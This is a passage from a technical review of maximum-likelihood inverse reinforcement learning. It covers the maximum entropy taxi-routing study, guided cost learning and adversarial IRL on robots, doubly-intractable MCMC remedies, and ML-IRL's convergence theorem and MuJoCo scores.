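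A concave log-likelihood can still have more than one maximum. If the miles of fast road and slow road add up to the same total on every route, raising both weights equally changes no probabilities, so the data cannot distinguish the two rewards. The log-likelihood can also have no finite maximum. If no driver in the data ever takes a hard left, although some routes include one, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight for hard lefts falls. A penalty on large weights prevents this. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for sampling error in the feature counts leads to a MAP estimate with such a penalty. Their fitting algorithm has a similar effect, so their taxi model was not a pure maximum-likelihood fit.

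The concavity comes from the demonstrator model, so it would help a Bayesian method too. The logarithm of a Gaussian prior is also concave, so combining that prior with this likelihood gives a posterior with a single peak, the shape that PolicyWalk's mixing proof relies on. A sampler would still need a backward pass for every proposal.

### Correcting for random transitions

On a road network, each turn leads to a known street. When actions have random outcomes instead, the 2008 model multiplies the weight of each path by the probability of its transitions. Ziebart and colleagues present this as an approximation for cases where the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

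Gleave and Toyer show how it can fail with an example adapted from Ziebart's thesis. A safe path leads to a goal with a reward of 1. A shortcut reaches the same goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100. Without discounting, the safe path has a weight of e, the successful shortcut has half that weight, and the failed shortcut has almost none. The model therefore assigns a probability of one third to the demonstrator taking the shortcut and succeeding, and almost zero to taking it and failing. No policy can produce these probabilities, because the shortcut fails half the time.

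Maximum causal entropy removes the error by averaging over outcomes before exponentiating. The soft Q-values are 1 for the safe path and −49.5 for the shortcut, so the demonstrator takes the shortcut with probability of about 10⁻²². Soft value iteration computes these values. When the number of steps is fixed, it starts at the last step, where Q_soft is just the reward, and works backwards.

The gradient keeps its form. The log-probability of each recorded action is Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s), and Q_soft contains the discounted V_soft of the next state. Gleave and Toyer add up these terms along a demonstration, weighting the choice at step t by γᵗ. Each V_soft then cancels against the one in the following term, and the average over demonstrations is

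L(θ) = E_D[Σ γᵗ r(s, a)] − V_soft(s₀),

apart from a constant. Here E_D is an average over the demonstrations and s₀ is the starting state. Differentiating the log-sum-exp shows that the gradient of V_soft(s) is the average of the gradients of Q_soft(s, a), weighted by the policy's action probabilities. Applying this repeatedly gives

∇L(θ) = E_D[Σ γᵗ ∇r(s, a)] − E_π[Σ γᵗ ∇r(s, a)],

where E_π is an average over the behaviour of the policy π from soft value iteration. For a linear reward, ∇r is the feature vector, so this is again the observed features minus the expected ones.

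The cancellation is exact when transitions are deterministic. When they are random, it is exact only if every outcome appears in the demonstrations as often as its true probability implies, which a finite dataset achieves only approximately. The formula for L(θ) is concave even with random transitions, because V_soft is convex in the weights of a linear reward. But the formula then only approximates the log-likelihood of the recorded actions, so that log-likelihood is not guaranteed to be concave.

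### Matching features and maximising likelihood

The same algorithm can be derived without starting from a reward, by looking for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose expected feature counts equal the demonstrator's. The standard way to enforce these constraints is to give each feature a multiplier that penalises a mismatch. Gleave and Toyer show that, for any given multipliers, the best policy is the one soft value iteration returns for a linear reward with those multipliers as its weights. Adjusting the multipliers to reduce the mismatch is then the same step as following the likelihood gradient.

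So for linear rewards, feature matching and maximum likelihood are two descriptions of the same procedure. Feature matching explains why the resulting policy performs as well as the demonstrator, and maximum likelihood lets us replace the linear reward with a neural network.

Linear models need someone to choose suitable features by hand. To avoid this, *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) represents the reward with a neural network, so ∇r is the derivative of the reward with respect to the network's weights. For each state and action, the learner subtracts the expected visits from the observed visits and passes the difference back through the network. Each gradient still requires only one forward solve and one forward pass through the MDP, even if the network has millions of weights.

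The guarantees do not carry over when the reward is no longer a linear function of the weights. The likelihood can then have several peaks, and there is no fixed list of features that the learner could match to ensure equal performance. Gleave and Toyer acknowledge that the original maximum entropy justification no longer applies, but say the method still seems to work well in practice.

### The taxi study

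Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the sparse GPS readings to roads and divided the traces into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of these as too short, too circular or too noisy, then used a fifth of the rest (about 1,850 trips) for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

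Each road segment was a state, and the roughly 900,000 actions were the possible moves from one segment to the next. Each trip's destination gave it a slightly different MDP, but all trips shared one set of weights. The 22 features were the miles driven on each category of road, by type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. Ziebart and colleagues later converted the learned weights into seconds, with a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment that discouraged routes made of many short roads.

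"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" normalised over a fixed class of "reasonably good paths", rather than every possible route, to save time and limit loops. The problem remained concave, but the resulting probabilities are relative to the selected set of routes.

Ziebart and colleagues compared maximum entropy IRL with three other approaches. The time-based model predicts the fastest route from road speeds. Maximum margin planning fits weights that make each demonstrated route clearly better than the alternatives, and has trouble when drivers behave inconsistently. The action-based model uses the Boltzmann formula with optimal Q-values, as Bayesian IRL does. They tested the action-based model using both its most probable route and the route with the highest reward under its learned weights.

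| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the maximum entropy model's improvements are significant at the 1 per cent level, but they are small. Compared with the action-based model's lowest-cost route, the gain is about one percentage point in shared distance and about two in closely matched trips, or about 165 of the 7,403. The action-based model already achieves more than four-fifths of the maximum entropy model's gain in shared distance over the time-based model. The difference in log-probability is more substantial, making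 the average route about 2.9 times as probable under the maximum entropy model. Ziebart and colleagues are inconsistent about which routes they used for this last measure, giving the training set in the text and the withheld paths in the table's caption.

The same model can predict where a taxi is going. For each of five destinations, Ziebart and colleagues divided the summed weight of all routes to it from the taxi's current position by the summed weight of all routes to it from the starting point, then multiplied the result by a prior. This is Bayesian inference over destinations with a point estimate of the reward. It takes little extra computation because there are only five candidates and the backward pass already computes the sums. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), also predicts the driver's decision at the next intersection.

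### What the comparison leaves out

The taxi study compares two models of how drivers choose routes, learning a single set of weights for each. It does not compare a maximum-likelihood estimate with a posterior. The model that assigns probabilities to whole routes performed better than the one that assigns Boltzmann probabilities to the choices at each junction, but a Bayesian method could use either model.

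Averaging over a posterior might have changed little here. About 1,850 trips is a lot of evidence for 22 weights, so the posterior would probably have been narrow for most of the weights. Uncertainty about the reward matters more when there are few demonstrations or when the learner has to act somewhere new, but these test trips came from the same drivers and the same city.

The results also do not show that a posterior was infeasible to compute on this network. At the slow rate from the PolicyWalk example, about 32 changes per weight, 22 weights would require about 700 proposals per effective sample, or 70,000 for 100 effective samples. A gradient search of 500 steps would need 140 times fewer evaluations, though better step sizes for the sampler would narrow that gap. The 300,000 states make each evaluation slower under both methods. The gradient's advantage depends on the number of reward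 weights, which was small in this study.

### How exact the gradient has to be

The 2008 algorithm does not always compute the gradient of its own model. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Snoswell, Singh and Ye report that the published algorithms only approximate the expected visits, a finding Ziebart confirmed to them. In the shortcut example, for instance, the backward pass gives the shortcut a probability of one third. The forward pass then applies the true transition probabilities, so it sends the demonstrator to the bad state one time in six, while the model's formula gives that outcome a probability of almost zero. The taxi network has no random transitions, so this particular error should not affect it.

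Snoswell and colleagues give an exact alternative. For each transition, their algorithm combines the total weight of all path beginnings that lead to it with the total weight of all endings that follow. The basic version takes time proportional to the square of the longest demonstration's length, and a refinement reduces this to linear time. They report that exact gradients led to better reward learning and that the algorithm could handle a large dataset of real driving. They concede that approximate algorithms are often good enough for prediction.

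They also derive the 2008 formula for random transitions without its original approximation. The formula gives the distribution over paths that is closest to the environment's dynamics among those that match the feature counts. This derivation justifies the formula better but doesn't change it, so the formula still gives the impossible prediction in the shortcut example.

In *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin study how much time a rougher gradient of the Boltzmann likelihood can save. The gradient requires the derivative of the optimal Q-values with respect to each weight. They computed this derivative in three ways: by repeating a recursion until it converged, by inverting a matrix on the assumption that a small change in reward does not change the optimal policy, and by taking a single step of the recursion.

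In a simulated sailing task with six features and 5,120 expert trajectories, 100 iterations of the search took 332 seconds with the full recursion, 53 with the matrix and 35 with the single step. All three versions earned the same reward as the expert. Ratia and colleagues call the matrix method an approximation, but by Choi and Kim's argument its assumption holds almost everywhere, so it should give the same derivative as the full recursion. The single step is an approximation, since it ignores most of a weight's effect on later rewards, but it made the search nearly ten times faster than the full recursion did.

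Not every method that returns a point estimate has this tolerance. Ratia and colleagues also tested MWAL, which adjusts reward weights to match feature expectations directly. With the single-step approximation, MWAL failed to find a sensible policy in either of their two gridworlds.

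## Guided cost learning and adversarial IRL: estimating the normalising term from samples (2015 to 2018)

The backward pass that worked on Pittsburgh's roads stores one number for every state, which is impossible for a robot arm because its positions and speeds are continuous. Dividing them into a grid is also impractical, since one of the robot tasks below has a 32-dimensional state, and ten values for each dimension would give 10³² cells. The transition probabilities are usually unknown too, because nobody can say exactly how a plate will slide against a rack. Gleave and Toyer point out that computing the normalising term Z exactly is equivalent to solving an entropy-regularised reinforcement learning problem to optimality.

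Guided cost learning (2016) and adversarial IRL (2017) estimate the normalising term from sampled behaviour instead of computing it exactly. They extended maximum-likelihood IRL from grid worlds to robot control.

### Neural rewards, still on a grid

The earlier neural rewards described in the previous section still needed a grid. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner tested their network on two artificial maps. In Binaryworld, every cell is randomly red or blue, and a cell's reward depends on how many cells are blue in the three-by-three block centred on it. Four blue cells give a positive reward, five give a negative one, and any other number gives zero. No weighted sum of the nine colours can express that rule. The network recovered it accurately from 128 demonstrations, while a method based on Gaussian processes needed more data to do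 well. On the other map, Objectworld, the Gaussian process method learned from fewer demonstrations than the network.

After every network update, the algorithm still ran value iteration over the whole map (32 × 32 cells in Objectworld), so it could only handle environments small enough to solve exactly.

### Estimating Z by importance sampling

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, gave up the exact solution. They write the model in terms of a cost c(τ), which is the negative of the return of a trajectory τ, so a trajectory has probability exp(−c(τ)) / Z. For N demonstrations, the quantity to minimise is the negative log-likelihood,

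L(θ) = (1/N) Σ c(τᵢ) + ln Z(θ).

The first term is easy to compute. For the second, they draw M trajectories from some other distribution q, whose probabilities they can evaluate, and use importance sampling:

Z(θ) ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

Dividing by q corrects for q producing some trajectories more often than others. The gradient uses the same weights, wⱼ = exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ). It is the average gradient of the cost over the demonstrations minus a weighted average of the cost gradient over the samples, where trajectory j has weight wⱼ / Σw. This is the difference between observed and expected features, with the expected part now estimated from samples.

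The estimate can be very poor if q is a bad match. Suppose there are 1,000 possible trajectories, of which one has exp(−c) = 1,000 and the rest have exp(−c) = 1, so Z is 1,999. If q is uniform and M is 50, the samples exclude the good trajectory about 95 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then 1,000. If they include it once, the estimate is 20,980. The estimate is right on average but almost never close. Suppose instead that q gives the good trajectory a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. Every sample then has a weight of 1,998 or 2,000, so even one sample gives an accurate estimate of Z.

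The ideal q is proportional to exp(−c), which is how the demonstrator would behave if the current cost were the true one. Earlier sample-based methods kept q fixed, either uniform or close to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning improves it as the cost changes, by repeating four steps:

1. Run the current controller and record the trajectories.
2. Add them to all the trajectories from earlier rounds.
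3. Update the cost with the importance-sampled gradient.
4. Improve the controller a little, so that it has a lower expected cost and a higher entropy.

In the fourth step, Finn and colleagues fit a linear model of the dynamics at each time step to the latest runs, compute a better controller for that model, and limit how far the new controller may move from the old one. The robot doesn't need a model of the dynamics in advance. Gleave and Toyer note that a few steps of reinforcement learning after each cost update can be enough. The importance weights correct for the remaining gap between the controller and the ideal q, provided the gap is not too large.

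Finn and colleagues found that with small batches of samples, the objective often became unbounded unless they added the demonstrations to the samples used to estimate Z. Otherwise, the network can keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations without affecting its estimate of Z. They also penalised costs that changed abruptly over time or failed to fall as a demonstration progressed. Without the penalty on abrupt changes, the simulated robot could not insert a peg into a hole.

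One test of the weights used a simple simulated system whose true distribution of trajectories was known. With the weights and the entropy term, the method came close to the distribution's mean and variance. Without the weights, it found a similar mean but greatly overestimated the variance. Without the entropy term, the learned behaviour had no variance.

### Dishes and almonds

Finn and colleagues then trained a two-armed PR2 robot to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. They guided one arm by hand through 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task. The controller set the torques on the arm's seven joints 20 times a second for five seconds. A cost function they wrote by hand for the dish task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

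The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, used a fixed q. The table gives the success rate for the dish and, for pouring, the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup. Guided cost learning produces a controller along with the cost. The last column gives the results when Finn and colleagues discarded that controller and trained a new one on the finished cost.

| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, original controller | Guided cost learning, new controller |
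|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, no learned features | 0% | 0% | not available |

Learning took only 90 robot runs for the dish, and 75 and 130 for the two cup positions in the pouring task. Relative entropy IRL used 100 and 150, so a smaller number of samples does not explain its failure.

In the pouring task, a new controller trained on the learned cost delivered only 34 per cent of the almonds. Finn and colleagues explain that on complex tasks the cost tends to fit the demonstrations only locally, near the trajectories the original controller has visited. For such tasks, they suggest keeping the original controller and discarding the cost. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that likelihood fitting can teach a real robot a skill, but weaker evidence that it can infer the reward behind the skill.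 Finn and colleagues also tried to learn costs directly from image pixels, but found the problem too underdetermined.

### A classifier that learns the normalising term

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two models against each other. The generator produces artificial examples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an example is real. If the real data have density p and a fixed generator has density q, the best possible discriminator outputs p / (p + q).

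Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, noticed that guided cost learning is a GAN of a special kind. The demonstrations are the real data and the controller is the generator. Since the controller's density q is known, the discriminator only has to learn p, and it can take the form of the maximum entropy model:

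D(τ) = (exp(−c(τ)) / Z) / (exp(−c(τ)) / Z + q(τ)).

The log odds that τ is a demonstration are then −c(τ) − ln Z − ln q(τ). This is a logistic regression in which ln Z enters only through the intercept. If Z is too small, the discriminator classifies too many of the controller's trajectories as demonstrations, so training raises Z.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues prove that the value of Z that minimises the classification loss equals the importance-sampling estimate computed on an equal mixture of demonstrations and samples. At that Z, the gradient of the classification loss equals the gradient of the estimated likelihood objective. The generator's loss is the expected cost minus the entropy, plus a constant, as in guided cost learning. Training the classifier therefore also fits a reward by maximum likelihood.

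### Adversarial IRL

The proof came without an experiment, but Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested the GAN version of guided cost learning on four simulated control tasks in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found it ineffective on all but the simplest task. They attribute this to the use of whole trajectories, which produces high-variance estimates and makes the discriminator overfit. Errors in log-probability add up along a trajectory, so if each of 100 steps is wrong by 0.1 in the same direction, the trajectory's weight is wrong by a factor of about 22,000.

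Their own method, adversarial IRL, classifies one state and action at a time:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where f is a neural network and π is the current policy. The policy trains on the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − ln π(a | s). Adding that up along a trajectory gives the sum of f plus an entropy bonus, so the policy is solving the forward problem for f. If training converges, the policy matches the demonstrator, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere, and f(s, a) equals the log of the demonstrator's action probability. Under maximum causal entropy this is Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s), a quantity called the advantage.

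V_soft takes the place of Z in this formula. As on the road network, V_soft(s) is the log of the summed weight of every path that could follow from s, at least when transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting. Training the classifier absorbs this term into f, so the learner never computes the sum. In the derivation by Fu and colleagues, the discriminator's gradient equals the likelihood gradient only when the policy is already optimal for the current f, so the match with maximum likelihood is not exact during training. Proofs for methods that alternate between policy and reward updates without reaching that optimum came later.

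Each algorithm learned from 50 demonstrations by a simulated expert. The table shows the average score over five runs. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a similar method with an unrestricted discriminator, learns a policy but doesn't recover a reward.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN version of guided cost learning | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
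| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| Adversarial IRL | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

On imitation benchmarks, adversarial IRL performs about as well as GAIL, so inferring a reward did not reduce its performance much. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks amount to testing on the training set, since nothing changes between learning and evaluation.

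### Learning a reward that transfers

People usually want a reward instead of a policy so that they can use it in a new environment. The advantage is a poor reward for that purpose because it scores each action by how good it was in the training environment. If the demonstrator always went left around a wall, the advantage is still higher for going left after the wall is moved.

The underlying ambiguity comes from reward shaping. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the added terms cancel along a trajectory except at its ends. Behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish a shaped reward from the original. If a shaped reward is learned as a function of state and action, its Φ(s′) term depends on the old dynamics and no longer cancels when the same action leads to a different state.

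Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks,

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network h can absorb the shaping, which leaves g as the reward to transfer. "Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value function plus a constant, if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the transitions satisfy a condition called decomposability. This condition fails, for example, for a robot that must move to an adjacent square of a chessboard at every step. Every path alternates between black and white, so a bonus on all the white squares would not change the robot's behaviour and demonstrations could never reveal it. Letting the robot stand still during training satisfies the condition, because the robot would then stop on a white square to collect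 the bonus.

In small random MDPs with 16 states, the state-only reward matched the true one up to a constant and gave optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities. A reward that also depended on the action did only slightly better than acting at random. Fu and colleagues then moved to continuous tasks. When they changed the position of a maze's walls after training, only adversarial IRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. They also trained on a four-legged "ant", then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130.3. The policy GAIL had learned before the change scored −58.8, and the two GAN versions of guided cost learning scored about −44.

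These results show that the learned reward kept some information about the goal after the change, more than the other methods did. But a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5 on the disabled ant, and the policy trained on the learned reward reached only about 41 per cent of that score. Fu and colleagues describe the behaviour in their transfer tests as optimal or near-optimal, which seems too generous for the ant.

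The theorems also cover fewer cases than the experiments might suggest. Many rewards depend on actions, such as a penalty for using energy, and a state-only network cannot represent them. This may be why the state-only version scored about half as much as the full version on Half-Cheetah. Later, *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) aimed for transferable rewards that depend on both state and action. *oIRL* (2020) described adversarial methods as having had "some success" in separating rewards from dynamics.

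Gleave and Toyer point out that when episodes can end early, adversarial IRL cannot learn a reward for having finished, because the discriminator receives no data from after the end of an episode. The unknown constant in g then affects when the policy ends an episode. The policy gets more reward by never finishing if the constant makes every reward positive, and by finishing as soon as it can if the constant makes every reward negative. They cite a finding by Kostrikov and colleagues that a fixed positive reward for every step before termination is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping in one standard benchmark. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a method has inferred anything.

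A Bayesian would add that the state-only restriction is an assumption about the reward, and the demonstrations cannot confirm it.

### Noise in a gradient and noise in a ratio

Despite these problems, both methods fitted neural rewards without computing Z, since a gradient search needs only the gradient of ln Z. That gradient is an expectation over trajectories, so it can be estimated from samples, and the errors in successive estimates largely cancel.

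In the ten-trial example from the first section, the gradient per trial is 0.8 − σ(d). Suppose we could not compute σ(d) and had to estimate it at each step by simulating ten choices. Near the peak, each estimate would typically be off by about 0.13. With a step size of 0.1, the search would still settle around the right answer, d = ln 4, and fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.07. A smaller step size would reduce the fluctuation. Errors that are always in the same direction do not cancel, so the search still needs a sampling policy that roughly tracks the reward as it changes.

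The accept-or-reject step of MCMC needs the ratio of two normalising terms. Take a linear reward with weights θ, and let F be the total feature counts of N demonstrations that share the same start and goal. To decide on a move from θ to θ′, the sampler needs

p(θ′ | D) / p(θ | D) = [p(θ′) / p(θ)] × exp((θ′ − θ)·F) × [Z(θ) / Z(θ′)]ᴺ.

The evidence p(D) cancels, as it did in PolicyWalk, but the Z terms remain because they depend on the weights. An error in their ratio compounds with each demonstration, just as errors from approximate forward solves would in PolicyWalk.

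Estimates of the acceptance ratio that are right on average can also bias the sampler permanently. Suppose there are only two possible rewards, A and B, with equal posterior probability, so the sampler should accept every move between them. It computes the ratio exactly for moves from A to B, but for moves from B to A its estimate is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The average is correct, but the sampler can't accept a move more than 100 per cent of the time, so it accepts these moves only 75 per cent of the time. In the long run it spends 57 per cent of its time at B instead of 50, and running the chain for longer doesn't remove this bias.

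### Double intractability and its remedies

Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2012, dating from 2006) gave this problem its name in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*. Ordinary MCMC is already approximate unless it runs forever. If the likelihood contains a normalising term Z that depends on the parameters, each step also requires an infeasible computation. They warn that inserting approximate values of Z can give useful results but does not produce a chain with the correct long-run distribution.

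Their remedy is the exchange algorithm, which *A categorical account of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2026) describes as a major breakthrough. In IRL it would work as follows. The sampler proposes new weights θ′ and generates one synthetic demonstration for each real one, using a demonstrator whose true weights are θ′. It then asks whether the two sets of weights would do well to exchange datasets, with θ′ taking the real demonstrations and θ the synthetic ones. Each Z appears once above and once below the line for every demonstration, so they all cancel. For the linear model with a symmetric proposal, the acceptance ratio becomes

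[p(θ′) / p(θ)] × exp((θ′ − θ)·(F − F_syn)),

where F_syn is the total feature counts of the synthetic demonstrations. The difference between observed and expected features has returned, with one simulated dataset standing in for the expectation. Suppose the real taxi drivers covered 600 miles of interstate, the synthetic ones covered 580, and the proposal raises the interstate weight by 0.01. The last factor is then exp(0.2), or about 1.22, which favours the move.

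This ratio is also noisy, but the noise does not distort the result. The two-reward example went wrong because the noise differed between the two directions. In the exchange algorithm, the noise comes from data simulated under the proposed weights, and Murray and colleagues show that this makes moves in the two directions balance exactly. The noise still causes extra rejections, which can slow the chain. *Noisy Monte Carlo* (2014) notes that the algorithm may mix poorly on random field models, a class of models for grids and networks of interacting variables.

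The larger difficulty is that the synthetic data must be exact samples from the model. In IRL, drawing a demonstration for the weights θ′ requires the optimal soft policy for θ′, so every proposal needs a complete forward solve. On a small grid that solve would also provide Z, so the exchange algorithm saves no computation. On a robot, nobody can do the solve exactly. Even if perfect controllers were already available, 1,000 proposals with 20 synthetic demonstrations each would take 20,000 runs of the dish task, or about 28 hours of arm movement at five seconds a run. Guided cost learning needed 90 runs. For a network with thousands of weights, 1,000 proposals would also be very few.

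Statisticians often replace the exact draw with the end of a long MCMC run, which *Evidence and Bayes factor estimation for Gibbs random fields* (2013) calls a pragmatic approach. However, *Exact and Approximate MCMC for Doubly-intractable Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025) warns that this substitution destroys the algorithm's theoretical validity. The resulting error may be small, and *On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* (2013) says that results from Markov chain theory can bound the distance between an approximate chain and a hypothetical exact one. In IRL, a partly trained policy could supply the approximate draws, but we would need a similar bound and would have to know how far the policy was from optimal.

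Pseudo-marginal methods replace the likelihood with a random estimate that is never negative and is correct on average, and they keep the estimate for the current parameters until the chain next moves. The chain then still has the right long-run distribution. But the likelihood contains 1/Z, and importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate of Z, not of 1/Z. If the estimates of Z are 1 and 3 with equal chance, their average is 2, but the average of their reciprocals is 2/3 instead of 1/2. Writing the reciprocal as an infinite series and cutting it off at a random point can remove this bias, but it takes more samples and occasionally gives negative estimates. Noise also slows the chain, which can stay where it is for a long time after drawing a very high estimate. Keeping the noise under control takes more samples as the number of demonstrations grows.

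A sampler can also follow noisy gradients and drop the accept-or-reject step altogether, which introduces errors of a different kind.

Double intractability in this strict sense applies to models that assign probabilities to whole trajectories. PolicyWalk's Boltzmann likelihood instead normalises over the actions at each recorded choice, and that sum is easy to compute when there are only a handful of actions. The exchange algorithm cannot remove PolicyWalk's forward solves, because it has to evaluate the unnormalised probability of the data, which under the Boltzmann model still depends on the Q-values that those solves compute.

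## One policy update per reward update: single-loop ML-IRL and IQ-Learn

Guided cost learning and adversarial IRL both change the reward before the policy has fully adapted to it, but neither came with a proof that the combined process converges. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) gave such a proof for a simpler algorithm of this kind, called ML-IRL. IQ-Learn, published a year earlier, searches over Q-values and so needs no separate reward model.

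Exact maximum-likelihood IRL has two nested loops. The outer loop changes the reward, and the inner loop finds the optimal soft policy for each new reward. Econometricians use the same structure to estimate people's preferences from sequences of decisions, such as when to retire. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024) explain the connection in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, the journal version of the ML-IRL paper. In the econometric models, a person picks the action that maximizes the sum of its Q-value and a random term only they can see. If the random terms follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of a maximum causal entropy demonstrator.

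Econometricians also avoid the inner loop by estimating the policy directly from how often people chose each action in each state, then fitting a reward to that policy. The results are biased when there are few observations per state, as in a continuous state space, where hardly any state occurs twice.

Training a simulated robot from scratch typically takes on the order of a million simulation steps, so an inner loop that does this for each of 200 reward updates would take about 200 million. ML-IRL used one or two million steps in total.

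### Moving the policy and the reward together

ML-IRL starts from any policy and any reward parameters θ, then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the soft Q-values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Switch to a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its soft Q-value.
3. Draw one trajectory from the demonstrations, and run the new policy to produce another.
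4. Add up γᵗ∇r(s, a) along each trajectory, subtract the policy's total from the demonstrator's, and move θ by α times the difference.

The first two steps are one round of soft policy iteration. Repeating them with a fixed reward would lead to the optimal soft policy, but ML-IRL does only one round before it changes the reward. The last step uses the usual gradient, observed minus expected, but takes the expected part from a policy that is not yet optimal.

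This works if the policy improves faster than the reward moves. Let eₖ be the largest gap between the soft Q-values of the current policy and the optimal ones for the current reward. Zeng and colleagues show that

eₖ ≤ γeₖ₋₁ + c‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖,

where c is a constant. The policy improvement shrinks the old gap by a factor of γ, and the latest change in the reward adds to it. If γ = 0.9 and each reward step adds 0.01, the gap eventually falls to about 0.1 or less, however bad the first policy was. Reward steps a tenth of the size would reduce that to 0.01.

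In the robot experiments, the soft Q-values in the first step are only estimates. For each reward update, Zeng and colleagues ran several updates of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with an entropy bonus, over ten episodes. They used a step size of 0.003 for the policy and Q-value networks and 0.0001 for the reward network. The practical version therefore gives the policy more time to adjust to each new reward than the exact one-to-one alternation in the theory.

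### What the convergence theorem covers

Suppose ML-IRL runs for K iterations with a reward step size proportional to 1/√K. The theorem bounds the averages, over the run, of the largest error in the policy's log-probabilities and the squared length of the likelihood gradient. Both averages fall at least as fast as 1/√K, so reducing them tenfold may take 100 times as many iterations.

The proof assumes that the reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with θ. It also assumes that, under every policy, the demonstrator can reach any state from any other and the influence of the starting state fades at a geometric rate. Strictly speaking, this excludes tasks with a final state, such as the destination of a taxi trip.

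When the reward is a neural network, the gradient is only guaranteed to approach zero, so the search may end at a local maximum or a saddle point. When the reward is linear, the objective is concave, so any point where the gradient is zero is a global maximum, though several sets of weights may reach that maximum. To prove convergence to a single set, Zeng and colleagues assume that the true reward of one reference action is known in every state. Without this assumption, the learned policy still approaches the demonstrator's, but the weights may not approach the true ones.

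The theorem also provides only weak support for using ML-IRL on robots, so the case for it in MuJoCo rests on its experimental scores. In the 2024 paper, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that one of the theorem's constants grows with the square root of the number of states times the number of actions, which makes the bound useless for a continuous state space. They also allow for errors in the estimated Q-values, but these errors add a term to the bound that further iterations do not remove.

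### Scores on simulated robots

Each learner in the table below received one demonstration, and the scores are averages over six runs. f-IRL is an earlier method that learns a state-only reward by matching how often the demonstrator visits each state. It also alternates between policy and reward updates, but has no convergence proof.

| Task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state-only reward | ML-IRL, state-action reward | Expert |
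|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 1,154 | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 3,016 | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

One of the two ML-IRL versions has the top score on every task, but its lead over f-IRL exceeds the reported spread between runs only on Ant. The ranking also changes with more data. With five demonstrations on Walker, f-IRL came first in the 2022 paper and ML-IRL came first in the 2024 paper. The 2024 paper also has f-IRL ahead on Humanoid. The two methods seem about equally good at imitation. Zeng and colleagues left out adversarial IRL, which performed poorly even after considerable tuning.

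The comparison with IQ-Learn is less reliable. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) reported scores of 3,546 on Hopper, 5,077 on Half-Cheetah and 5,134 on Walker from one demonstration, all higher than either version of ML-IRL. Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce these results and describe IQ-Learn's training as unstable. For Ant and Humanoid they copied the published scores, but the expert on Ant in the original paper was weaker, scoring 4,700. On Ant, IQ-Learn reached 93 per cent of its expert's score, and ML-IRL reached 84 per cent of its expert's.

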